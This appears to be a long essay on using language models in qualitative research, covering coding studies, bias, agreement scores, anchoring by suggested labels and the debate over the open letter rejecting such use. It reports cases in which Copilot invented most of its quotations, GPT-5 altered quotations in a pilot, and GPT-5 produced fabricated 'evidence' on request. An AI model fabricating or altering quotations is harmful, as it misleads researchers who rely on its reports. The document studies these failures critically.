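In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Van den Berkmortel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the autumn of 2025. They used 317 articles, about 276,000 words, from *De Limburger*, a newspaper in the south of the Netherlands. Two researchers read all the articles and developed a set of themes, and each model did the same independently. The researchers and the models produced similar broad accounts, which moved from praise for nurses in 2020 to exhaustion and conflict, and then to a changed situation after the pandemic.

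Both models made "heroes" a separate theme. The human researchers had given it less prominence because they had already studied the valuation of nurses and wanted to concentrate on other things. They now say this shows how expertise can create blind spots, and that the models' version was a useful correction. But the researchers had noticed that the early articles also reported better working conditions inside the hospitals, a less obvious theme that both models missed.

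The researchers then gave both models the human codebook and 31 of the articles. The primary human coder applied codes 138 times, GPT-5 181 times and Gemini 183 times. The human used the code for exhausted nurses 16 times, GPT-5 38 times and Gemini 27 times, which accounts for much of the difference. In one article, a hospital spokesman says that processing the administration will be "all hands on deck". Both models applied the code to this sentence, although it is about paperwork. That is an easy mistake to make in four years of articles about overworked nurses, and the kind one would expect from a pull towards the typical.

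In a pilot, GPT-5 skipped paragraphs, altered quotations and applied codes meant for hospitals to restaurants and hotels. Some of these failures went away after the researchers tightened the definitions, added examples and gave the model one article at a time.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

A large study can often still give sound results if a model's mistakes are spread evenly. Mistakes that fall more on one group than another are worse. Suppose that 20% of refugees and 20% of their neighbours express a certain hope, and that a model wrongly adds the label to another 5% of the refugees and 15% of the neighbours. The results will show 25% of refugees and 35% of neighbours expressing it. The researcher will see a cultural difference that does not exist, and a larger sample will only make that difference look more certain.

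In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found errors of this kind when GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 analyzed interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. Interviewers had asked 2,407 parents about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, separating ambitions, such as a child becoming a doctor, from aspirations, such as a child living with dignity. They divided aspirations into religious and secular.

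All three models applied most codes too often. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but three times as common in GPT-3.5's. For many codes, the errors also varied with characteristics of the parent or child, such as refugee status, sex and education. The sociologists' labels showed that refugees more often had low educational ambitions for their children, but GPT-3.5's did not. GPT-3.5's labels also showed lower ambitions for sons than for daughters, a difference that the sociologists' labels did not support.

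Ashwin and colleagues suspect that the bias reflects preconceptions from the models' training text, in which Rohingya parents hardly appear. The set-up probably contributed too, because the models worked from machine translations into English and coded each question and answer without the rest of the interview. Much smaller models, which the researchers trained only on the sociologists' labels, did better, showing signs of this bias on just one of 19 codes. The journal version, which appeared online in 2025, reached the same conclusion. GPT-3.5's particular errors may not persist in current models, but the check is still worth making, and it requires some interviews that people have coded carefully.

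Some researchers go further and ask a model to answer questions as a member of a certain group would. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), with 3,200 human participants and four models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. The models' answers varied less than those of real group members and often resembled what outsiders imagine the group would say. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so words that appear near a group's name may well come from someone outside the group. The loss of variety is a serious defect for researchers interested in particular cases, because they often do interviews to hear from people who differ from the rest of their group.

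### What agreement scores measure

Most of these studies judge a model by its agreement with human coders, and the scores are easy to misread. In the focus-group study, GPT-4o agreed with the human coders on 96% of decisions. But most decisions were about codes that plainly did not apply. The humans left the code off in 2,230 of the 2,352 decisions, so a program that never applied any code would have scored 95%.

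Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), corrects for this. *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both coders assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. Over all the decisions in the study, *p*ₒ is 0.96 and *p*ₑ is 0.89, so kappa is about 0.67. (Turner and colleagues calculated it for each code separately and report an average of 0.71.) Values in this range are conventionally called substantial agreement. Even so, the humans had not applied 57 of the 151 labels that GPT-4o assigned, more than a third.

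Kappa uses the human labels as the answer key, so a disagreement counts against the model even when the human coders were wrong. When the coders reread the passages that GPT-4o had labelled "excitement", they found that many of the students did sound excited, which means that some of the model's apparent errors were the coders' mistakes.

Agreement also depends on where each coder begins and ends a passage. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, and got 0.703 between the two humans, 0.487 between the primary human coder and GPT-5, and 0.507 between that coder and Gemini. They concede that much of the gap may come from the human marking three sentences as one passage where the models marked them as three separate passages. The two humans had also built the codebook together and met regularly until they agreed on every code, so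 a third researcher who had missed those meetings might have scored below 0.703 too.

Sometimes two interpretations differ without either being wrong. In a study of how a newspaper portrayed nurses, the human researchers and Gemini identified a new crisis of staff shortages in the last part of the pandemic. GPT-5 put the shortages under an earlier theme and described this period as a return to normal, in which the newspaper gradually lost interest. The first account describes the hospitals and the second describes the coverage. Either could be the better choice for this study, but an agreement score would count one of them as wrong.

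High agreement between coders can also be misleading. Two people and a model could all code a patient's "I felt fine" as an absence of symptoms when the patient had in fact been too embarrassed to mention the price. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed reflexive thematic analysis, reject agreement between coders as a test of its quality because the method treats the researcher's perspective as part of the analysis.

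An alternative is to ask experts which codes are better without telling them who produced them. Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, did this with 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers. They used several models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Four experts preferred the models' codes to those of experienced researchers 61% of the time, but complained that the models split the material into too many pieces and missed implicit meanings. The second complaint is slightly unfair, because the final prompt asked for "semantic" coding, which in Braun and Clarke's terms means coding what people explicitly say.

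This is good evidence that models can produce useful codes, and an agreement score would not have shown this. But blind raters can miss a misreading, because a code can be clear, relevant and elegantly worded and still misrepresent what the speaker meant. Geertz's warning about coherent stories applies here. Someone can only find such an error by comparing the code with something outside the passage, such as the rest of the interview or the speaker's own explanation.

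### Rare diseases as a test with known answers

Most of these difficulties don't arise in diagnosis, because a biopsy or a blood test can often show who was right. If models simply tended towards whatever is common, they should do badly with rare diseases.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the admission records of 158 patients at a large hospital in Chengdu, each with one of nine rare blood diseases. They removed the diagnoses but kept the descriptions of scans and test results, and asked each model for the ten most likely diagnoses. The records had never been public, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, listing the correct disease for 70.3% of patients.

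All seven models did poorly on the same four diseases, among them AL amyloidosis and Castleman disease, which can affect several organs and often begin with vague symptoms. These four have fewer published papers than most of the others, which fits the idea that models do worse on diseases with little training text. But the records of patients with these diseases also contained fewer of the keywords that point to a diagnosis. Acquired haemophilia has few published papers too, yet the models did especially well on it. This suggests that models may be able to diagnose a disease with a small literature if the record contains the right clues, though with only nine diseases the evidence is weak. The hospital's doctors had also tended to do worse on the patients on whom the models did poorly.

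The more accurate models generally gave more varied lists when the researchers repeated a question. Yu and colleagues think that when several rare diseases seem about equally likely, some variation gives the right one more chances to appear. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of zero for summaries, but that may be the wrong setting for someone looking for unusual explanations.

In a second stage, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases each, before and after seeing output from OpenAI's o1. Doctors who were not blood specialists improved enough that the difference between them and the specialists was no longer statistically significant. The specialists, who started at a high level, did not improve significantly. When the model's list left out the right disease, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse.

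Newer models have done better still. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, wrote one short case description for each of 40 rare diseases that orthopaedic surgeons may encounter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the right disease as their main diagnosis in 36 of the 40 cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 27. The study also tested 42 orthopaedic doctors. Working alone, the mid-career doctors were right 42% of the time and the senior ones 59%. After they saw Claude's suggestions, these figures rose to 69% and 83%. No doctor changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

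The doctors answered the same cases twice on one day, and no comparison group had a second try without the model. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from thinking again, but a gain of about 25 percentage points is hard to explain that way. The case descriptions matter more for judging how models handle unusual cases. Li and colleagues prepared them from a national registry, keeping the main symptoms, the important signs in bones and muscles, and the course of the disease, so someone had already decided which facts were relevant. A surgeon in a clinic has to work that out while seeing a child who limps, a parent who is mostly worried about school, and possibly a faint mark on the skin that nobody has mentioned.

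The studies can't show whether the rise from 70% to 90% came from these tidier descriptions or from a year of progress in the models. They also used different diseases, and the second was stricter because it counted only the main diagnosis.

Together they show that language models can handle unusual cases, if "unusual" means rare. A rare disease is unusual among patients, but it has a name and a description in the literature. Training may have exposed a model to more accounts of it than most doctors will ever read. This is a great help to a doctor who sees such a disease once in a career.

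The Madonna who appeared to Chiara Signorini was unusual in another way, because she fitted no category that anyone had in mind. The diagnostic studies could hardly include a case like that, and none did, because every patient needed an established diagnosis to serve as the right answer. The studies show that models are good at finding an uncommon category for a case, but they don't show how well models recognise that no existing category fits.

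### Where nobody can mark the answer

That distinction resembles a broader one between verifiable tasks, whose answers someone can check, and open-ended tasks, where success is harder to measure. Models are stronger at verifiable tasks.

Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and a program strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works very well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to become clear, as in choosing a research direction.

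METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, added some vaguer tasks to its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like interpreting an interview, and scoring philosophy has the same difficulty as agreement between coders, because somebody's judgement has to serve as the standard. Still, the results are recent, and they count against assuming that models improve as quickly at interpretation as they do on checkable problems. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended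 tasks, though in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology. They expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of its effects.

Both the sciences and the humanities include tasks with checkable answers and tasks that are open-ended. Anyone can verify a hole in a dam by looking at a drilled core. A historian can check a date, and a reader can confirm from a transcript that a remark about check boxes was only a suggestion. Models may improve quickly at such checkable tasks in any field. Deciding that a harmless-looking crack is worth drilling is open-ended. To test a model on that decision, researchers would have to give it the untidy site records and see whether it recommended drilling a core.

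## What changes when a model does the interpreting

Even if a language model interpreted interviews as well as a good researcher does, someone who accepted its interpretations would end up knowing different things from someone who had worked them out. The following example shows how. The patient, her words, her records and both analyses are invented.

### One passage, analysed twice

The public-health student asks Mrs D., a retired school cook of 63, how she came to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. She answers:

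> "I had them every morning to begin with, with my tea. Then my husband was poorly and I was doing his, eight o'clock, two o'clock, eight at night, he had a chart on the fridge. I felt fine. My daughter would say, Mum, have you had yours, and I'd say yes. [Laughs.] You do say yes. And after the funeral there was a carrier bag full of his, and I took it back to the chemist, and I thought, well, that's that done."

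In the first analysis, the student reads the whole interview before labelling anything, then goes through it again and codes it by hand. The student writes two codes beside this answer, "no symptoms" and "too busy caring for husband". Both codes are sensible, and a model would probably have suggested them too.

Rereading a week later, the student stops at "You do say yes". Mrs D. is admitting that she told her daughter what her daughter wanted to hear. She may be doing the same with the student. If so, "I felt fine" is more an answer she gives people who ask about her tablets than her reason for stopping them. The student puts a question mark beside "no symptoms".

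The last sentence is harder to explain. Mrs D. took back her husband's tablets, not her own, so it is unclear exactly what was done. The student looks up her refills and finds that Mrs D. collected her own tablets every month of her husband's illness, and for the last time in August, five weeks after the funeral. Being busy may explain the doses she missed in the spring, but it can't easily explain why she stopped for good in August, when she had more time than at any earlier point that year.

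The student tries another reading, in which tablets, her own as well as his, had become part of looking after him, and she stopped dealing with either when that job ended. The student finds this idea attractive but is wary of it, having lost a parent the previous winter. The student writes this down, as open self-examination is a large part of reflexive qualitative analysis, including Braun and Clarke's thematic analysis. The student then asks a colleague to read the passage without preparation, and the colleague thinks "that's that done" may refer only to the errand.

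The student then rereads the other 39 interviews, looking for people whose tablets depended on somebody else's routine. The student finds two more, and also a widower who began taking his tablets properly only after his wife died. The student keeps the theme but narrows it. The student also learns that the pharmacy records, which define "stopping" as the last refill, give a date for Mrs D. that is months after she began to skip doses.

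In the second analysis, the student uploads the forty transcripts and asks a current model for the main reasons people stop, with quotations. The model returns six themes. Mrs D. appears under "competing caring responsibilities", with her words about the chart on the fridge. The student checks the quotation against the transcript, finds it accurate and approves the theme.

| Step | What the second student works from | What the second student never meets |
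|---|---|---|
| Reading | Six themes, each with a few quotations | The rest of the interview, including the laugh and "You do say yes" |
| Coding | A label already attached to the passage | The difficulty of deciding what to call it |
| Rereading | The same quotation, checked for accuracy | The last sentence, which the model did not quote |
| Comparing with other evidence | Nothing, because the theme raises no question | The refill in August |
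| Looking for exceptions | The patients listed under the theme | The widower, who is not on the list |
| Revising | A better name for the theme | The rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them |

The model's theme is defensible. If the second student had given it the refill records and asked for rival readings, it might have proposed the reading about August before the first student thought of it. But the second student would have received that reading as another finished sentence with a quotation underneath. If an examiner asked why "that's that done" couldn't just mean the errand, the second student would have to read the interview to answer.

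Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, point out that a researcher has to check a model's output for omissions as well as errors. Errors appear in the output, but to find an omission, someone has to search the material that the model left out. Reading all the material would fill most of the gaps, but it would use up the time the model saved.

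The two analyses also produce different kinds of theme. Braun and Clarke distinguish a summary of a topic, such as "good experiences in healthcare", from a theme built around a shared meaning, such as "validation of my personhood". Glessmer (2026) summarises their test in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*: a researcher could think of a topic summary before looking at any data, but not a shared-meaning theme. By this test, "competing caring responsibilities" is a topic summary, because the student could have written it in the grant application.

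### The pull of a first suggestion

A researcher who disagrees with the theme is free to change it, as the second student might reply, but a first suggestion tends to pull later judgements towards it. This tendency is called anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

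A model's label carries information, unlike a random number from a wheel, so a reader who moves towards it may be moving towards the truth. But the label also changes the reader's task from deciding what a passage means to deciding whether the label is acceptable, and a passage can have several acceptable labels.

Suppose "no symptoms" and "broken routine" are equally defensible labels for each of 100 hypothetical passages. Researchers working alone would choose each label about half the time. If a model proposes "no symptoms" for every passage and careful reviewers reject only the labels they cannot defend, all 100 passages will be labelled "no symptoms". The results will then include no broken routines, even though the reviewers made no mistake about any passage.

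Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggested labels change the labels people choose. They hired 410 people online, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in 2022 in which New York residents discussed COVID-19 and their decisions about vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt from a fixed list of themes, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group saw only the excerpts. Others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a line of text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted.

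Among people who had not seen GPT-4's suggested labels, 40% of those labels won majority support. Among people who had seen them, 81% to 87% did, depending on how the labels were presented. Telling participants that the labels came from AI did not bring the figure close to 40%. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, produced an overlap of 65%.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded about New Yorkers. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unaided labels, with 4 of 200 excerpts. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, it had 19 and tied for second place.

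People who saw suggestions took longer, at 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without help, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for the difference. They also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community whose conversations they had read, but test questions mixed in with the task showed no significant change in how well they understood it. Those questions were easy and meant to catch people who weren't paying attention, so they can't rule out a real gain in understanding.

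The experiment had no expert answer key, so it can't show whether people abandoned correct answers for GPT-4's wrong ones. Unaided workers may have overlooked some mentions of data that GPT-4 picked up, and 19 may be nearer the truth than 4. The aided labels can't settle this, because the five people who appear to have judged independently all started from the same suggestion.

This defeats two common safeguards. Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with ones that people have checked. When Schroeder and colleagues used labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, GPT-4's F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although the model had not improved. Researchers also treat agreement between coders as a sign of reliability. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions,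 and on 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted.

Disagreement between coders often marks the passages that need a second look. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that several models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on those the models labelled differently. A team could use disagreement between models to choose which passages to discuss. But if all the coders see one model's label before choosing their own, some of the disagreement between them will never appear.

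Schroeder and colleagues warn that hired workers may be easier to sway than specialists or people who know the community. The second student, with a thesis at stake, has more reason to resist a bad label than someone paid by the task. But Schroeder and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Choi and others, in which analysts who saw a model's list of topics drew up different lists from analysts who did not. If the model were better than GPT-4, more of people's acceptance of its labels would be justified, but the aided labels would be no more independent.

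The timing of a model's suggestions seems to matter. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, report earlier experiments with usability evaluators, who watch people use software and note where they get stuck. Suggestions that arrived before the evaluators had made their own judgement led to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly what supports an existing idea. Later suggestions helped the evaluators check their work and increased their trust in the assistant. Interpreting interviews is a quite different task, but the first student could have asked a model for rival interpretations of Mrs D. with much less risk after reading the interview twice than before reading it at all.

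### The open letter and its replies

Some researchers think a model should have no part in interpreting qualitative data. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun, Clarke, Lupton and Fine, 2025), an open letter on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries, calls generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis". Its three grounds are that models cannot make meaning, that the work belongs to humans, and that the technology does social and environmental harm.

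The same journal, *Qualitative Inquiry*, published several replies in 2026. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's main concerns but denies that they justify rejecting every use. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that a model can legitimately support research when the researcher keeps close control, as with the software qualitative researchers already use to organise their codes. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026), in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object to treating "generative AI" as one method, because the term covers many models, including some that researchers can run and configure on their own computers.

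The letter argues that models cannot make meaning because they predict words statistically and do not understand them. None of the three replies depends on denying this. Greenhalgh accepts the concern about meaning-making but shifts the argument to epistemic authority, or who has the final say on what the data mean. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer want models to find alternative readings and negative cases, which are cases that count against an interpretation. A model could find the widower for the first student without understanding bereavement.

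If the claim is instead that models produce poor analyses, it can be tested. Jowsey and other colleagues tested this in a separate paper, using Microsoft's Copilot on five published datasets in September 2024. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, goes through one of these datasets, from a study of 12 parents and 21 practitioners. The original researchers had reported ten themes covering both groups. Copilot gave eight themes, all about parents. It also supplied eight quotations, seven of them fabricated and one altered.

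De Paoli replies that the test put all six phases of a thematic analysis into one prompt, with the whole dataset attached, and involved little attempt to improve the result. This seems right, and the leading models of late 2026 can divide such a job into steps themselves. De Paoli would ask whether a machine's results are close enough to a human analyst's, a question modelled on Alan Turing's test, instead of whether the machine understands. That standard works well for a topic summary but less well for a reflexive analysis, because Braun and Clarke deny that such an analysis has a correct result for the machine to come close to.

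According to the letter, interpretive work is human by nature, and reflexive approaches need a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". A positioned researcher's own experience shapes the reading, as a death in the family shaped the first student's reading of Mrs D. Friese and Nguyen-Trung offer an answer in another 2026 paper, the one Glessmer summarises. They write that reflexivity has never meant thinking alone, since researchers already think with books, diagrams and colleagues, and that a model adds one more partner.

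Researchers can ask a colleague to explain their reading of a passage. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (2026) argues that a model, by contrast, is a problematic extra researcher because nobody can easily examine what it was trained on or how that affects its readings. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer propose "technological reflexivity", which includes documenting prompts, attending to a model's biases and testing it on material held back for the purpose. Testing can reveal that a model keeps reading carers as overburdened, but not why, and running the model on one's own computer doesn't disclose its training text. People are often wrong about the sources of their own readings, though, so a colleague's explanation may be less reliable than it sounds.

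**It causes social and environmental harm.** The harms are the energy and other resources that data centres consume, and the conditions of the people who filter toxic material for AI companies. This objection doesn't depend on how well models interpret. Greenhalgh accepts the environmental concern but calls for governance instead of refusal. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer's point about local models is relevant because a small model on a university computer may do less damage than a frontier model in a data centre, though training it also used resources.

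The letter's third ground, harm, is difficult to limit in scope. If the harms rule out using a model to find negative cases in forty interviews, they presumably also rule out using one to debug a survival model. *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) reports that Jowsey and colleagues connect this ground with the other two. The connection may be that harm is harder to excuse when the benefit is doubtful. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the third ground depend on the benefit being doubtful, which the replies dispute.

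Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that refusing to use AI leaves much material unread. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, so the argument needs some care. One example is a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions, which two assistants would have needed most of an academic year to analyse. Goh also reports that the model agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time, but this is irrelevant to a method that rejects agreement as a test. One disagreement is more relevant, because it made the analysts reconsider what they meant by reasoning. The model had counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, and the analysts had dismissed it. They had already formed their own judgement, whereas the second student had not formed one when approving the theme about Mrs D.

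### "Models cannot" and "researchers must"

The letter claims both that models cannot interpret and that researchers must do the interpreting in reflexive research. People who hold one view usually hold the other, but neither implies the other, and the two are likely to fare differently over time.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of how software engineering students experience their reliance on AI, the researchers coded all their data by hand. Their reasons were that models are unsuited to latent meaning (what a speaker implies without stating it), draw unclear boundaries between themes, lack analytical depth and, as Braun and Clarke argue, cannot make meaning. The first three reasons are findings about particular models, so anyone who cites them in two years will have to check whether they still hold. No test of output can refute the fourth, because its defenders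 can always say that a perfect imitation of understanding is still an imitation. That also means it gives no grounds for expecting the output to be bad.

The second claim does not depend on the quality of the output. If the method consists of researchers examining how they came to their own reading of the evidence, nobody else can do it for them. A model may write a better analysis than the researcher would have, but that analysis will not record what the researcher noticed. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) argues that placing a model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions under which sound knowledge can form. In the case of Mrs D., the second student therefore had no chance to be puzzled by August.

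So the claim that researchers must interpret holds however much the models improve, but it is narrower than the letter's conclusion because it covers only reflexive methods. A researcher who only wants to know how many patients mention the price of their tablets is not using a reflexive method. The letter is not quite consistent about this, since its title concerns reflexive research but De Paoli quotes its statement that "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice". The claim also doesn't explain why anyone should choose a reflexive method if a model's analysis is more useful to patients. Its defenders can answer that somebody has to judge whether the analysis is more useful, and that people learn to judge interpretations by making them. The second part of that answer is a claim about training and needs its own evidence.

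The premise also does not support excluding models from "all phases", so the replies have the stronger argument here. The first student did all the interpreting that the method requires, and asking a model afterwards to search for negative cases would not undo any of it.

They may still underestimate how much interpreting a helper does. Wang and Kuang want models to act as mediators in research teams, for instance by showing where two members have read a passage differently, but they raise a problem with their own proposal: "if the AI decides which debates happen, isn't it already interpreting the data?" Surely it is, at least in part, because when a model selects six quotations from an interview, its selection determines what the interview is taken to be about. Friese and colleagues' condition of close researcher control is therefore harder to meet than it sounds, because researchers can't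 control what the model does with a passage they don't know exists.

### Analysis or "just chatting"

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis: Analyzing—Or Just Chatting?*, Nguyen and Welch (2026) examine how language models work and conclude that using them uncritically brings unacceptable epistemic risks, meaning risks of believing things without good grounds. One is that researchers mistake a model for a neutral instrument. Nguyen and Welch see the interpretation of meaning as the essence of qualitative analysis, and they call it an inherently human capability.

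When a model gives a poor analysis, enthusiasts tend to advise a better prompt. Nguyen and Welch's most useful argument, in a passage that Glessmer (2025) quotes in *Currently reading Nguyen & Welch (2025)*, is that this advice blames users for limits of the technology. It also makes the tool hard to fault, since a bad result can always be blamed on the wording. De Paoli, who faults the Copilot test partly for its prompt, thinks Nguyen and Welch have misunderstood the research. In De Paoli's view, researchers are studying the combination of person and model, and adjusting the prompt is part of finding out how that combination behaves.

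Both have a point, and which description fits depends on how the researcher decides when to stop adjusting the prompt. Rewording it until the themes look right is a kind of analysis when the researcher judges them from having read the interviews. If the researcher relies instead on a general sense of what themes look like, they are choosing among fluent answers, which can fairly be called "chatting".

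Friese and Nguyen-Trung, in the paper Glessmer summarises, accept part of the criticism but draw the opposite conclusion. They write that a chatbot asked to code a dataset produces something that looks like coding but may not have labelled the data passage by passage, although a current agent can do so. They would therefore give up line-by-line coding, which they see as an aid for people, who cannot hold forty interviews in mind at once. Instead, they want the researcher to question the material in a long conversation with the model and keep checking its answers against the data. The model supplies summaries, quotations and contrasts, while the researcher decides what they mean and why they matter.

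They therefore treat chatting with the model, done properly, as the analysis itself. The proposal deserves a trial, but it removes the stage at which the first student got into difficulty. A researcher who doesn't know there was a carrier bag won't ask a model about it. Glessmer likes the idea of using a model to find half-remembered quotations, but suspects that people under time pressure will accept whatever sounds plausible.

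### Less freedom for deeper tasks

A different proposal keeps the coding and limits the model's freedom. In *Depth and Autonomy*, a draft from October 2025, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh place each use of a model on two scales. Interpretive depth is how far the task depends on implied meaning and context rather than on what the words plainly state. Explaining what Mrs D. meant by "that's that done" requires deep interpretation, whereas listing every mention of a pharmacy requires little. Autonomy is how far the model, rather than a person, makes the decisions that affect the conclusions.

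Their rule is that a model must not have high autonomy on a deep task, and the deeper the interpretation, the more important it is to keep that autonomy low. They suggest treating the model as a capable second-year undergraduate who gets clear instructions and worked examples, has to cite the text for every suggestion, and refers difficult decisions to a supervisor. One reason to limit autonomy is that models have been less reliable on deep tasks. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) also found this when comparing people's and models' themes in research on human–robot interaction.

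They keep the model's autonomy low by dividing the work in two ways. In vertical decomposition, each step's output becomes the next step's input, and a person can check it in between. In horizontal decomposition, the model does separate pieces side by side, such as different sections of a long text or different questions about the same text. For the blood-pressure study, a model might first extract every remark about tablets, with its location, and the student would group these into provisional codes. The model would apply the codes, with permission to leave a passage uncoded, and then look for passages that count against each code. The student would decide what to change.

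*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of the AI systems that software developers want, divided the work in a similar way. Models looked for patterns across a large set of survey responses and cited the responses that supported each one, while the researchers kept the authority to interpret the patterns.

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh also rated 56 published social science articles for the depth of the task and the autonomy given to the model. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.14 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They treat this figure as purely descriptive, but it is little evidence that researchers were already giving models less freedom on deeper tasks.

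Their most striking result came when they gave GPT-5 a letter of political advice from Ali ibn Abi Talib to his governor in Egypt, dated AD 659. They asked for evidence that it advocated bicameralism, a legislature with two chambers, though the letter contains none. They ran each version of the prompt 50 times.

| Number of items requested | Average found without an explicit way out | Average found when the prompt allowed "There is no evidence for that!" |
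|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 7.36 | 0.16 |
| 0 to 10 | 5.26 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 supplied about five pieces of "evidence" even when the prompt allowed zero. Adding one sentence to the prompt almost eliminated them. The other leading models tested did the same to varying degrees, though newer models may refuse more readily. The experiment also shows that tight instructions alone can make the problem worse, since a model told to find six themes will tend to produce six whether or not the interviews contain them.

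A second experiment, on constitutional ideas in the same letter, gave decomposition more modest support. A single request, a two-stage process and a fully divided one all led to the same broad conclusion, but the divided versions were more detailed and better tied to quotations. Their scores for 17 constitutional elements never differed by more than two points out of ten, which shows they were consistent but not necessarily that they read the letter well. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh concede that the single request would have been enough for a one-sentence answer.

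The framework depends on the person at each checkpoint. Schroeder and colleagues' participants were in this position, making one small decision at a time and free to reject each suggestion, yet they still moved most of the way to GPT-4's labels. Dividing the work makes each decision easier to inspect, but it also gives the researcher many more suggestions to approve. The framework would protect the blood-pressure study much better if the student read the interviews before the first step. A model asked to extract remarks about Mrs D.'s own tablets could correctly leave out the carrier bag, which held her husband's, and a student who had not read the interviews might not notice the omission.

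## Why people stop checking a mostly reliable system

Dividing an analysis into small steps protects it only if the person at each step checks the output. People in aviation and heavy industry had this kind of job long before language models existed, and psychologists have studied how well they do it for decades.

In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed near Miami in clear weather. According to Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, investigators concluded that the crew had been concentrating on a cockpit light. Nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly losing height.

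### Watching a machine that works

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why such lapses are likely when a person monitors an automated system. Designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this task impossible. The computer considers more factors and works faster than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Designers who thought human judgement inadequate for making these decisions have no clear reason to think it adequate for approving them.

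Watching is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. The traditional way to keep operators alert was to make them write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (A researcher can tick "checked" beside a model's codes in the same way.)

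Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large to correct. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but language models often don't. Their prose is as fluent when a statistic is wrong as when it is right, and code based on a mistaken assumption may run without an error message. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later assessment based on published cases, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but Bainbridge's ironies remain.

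### Complacency and automation bias

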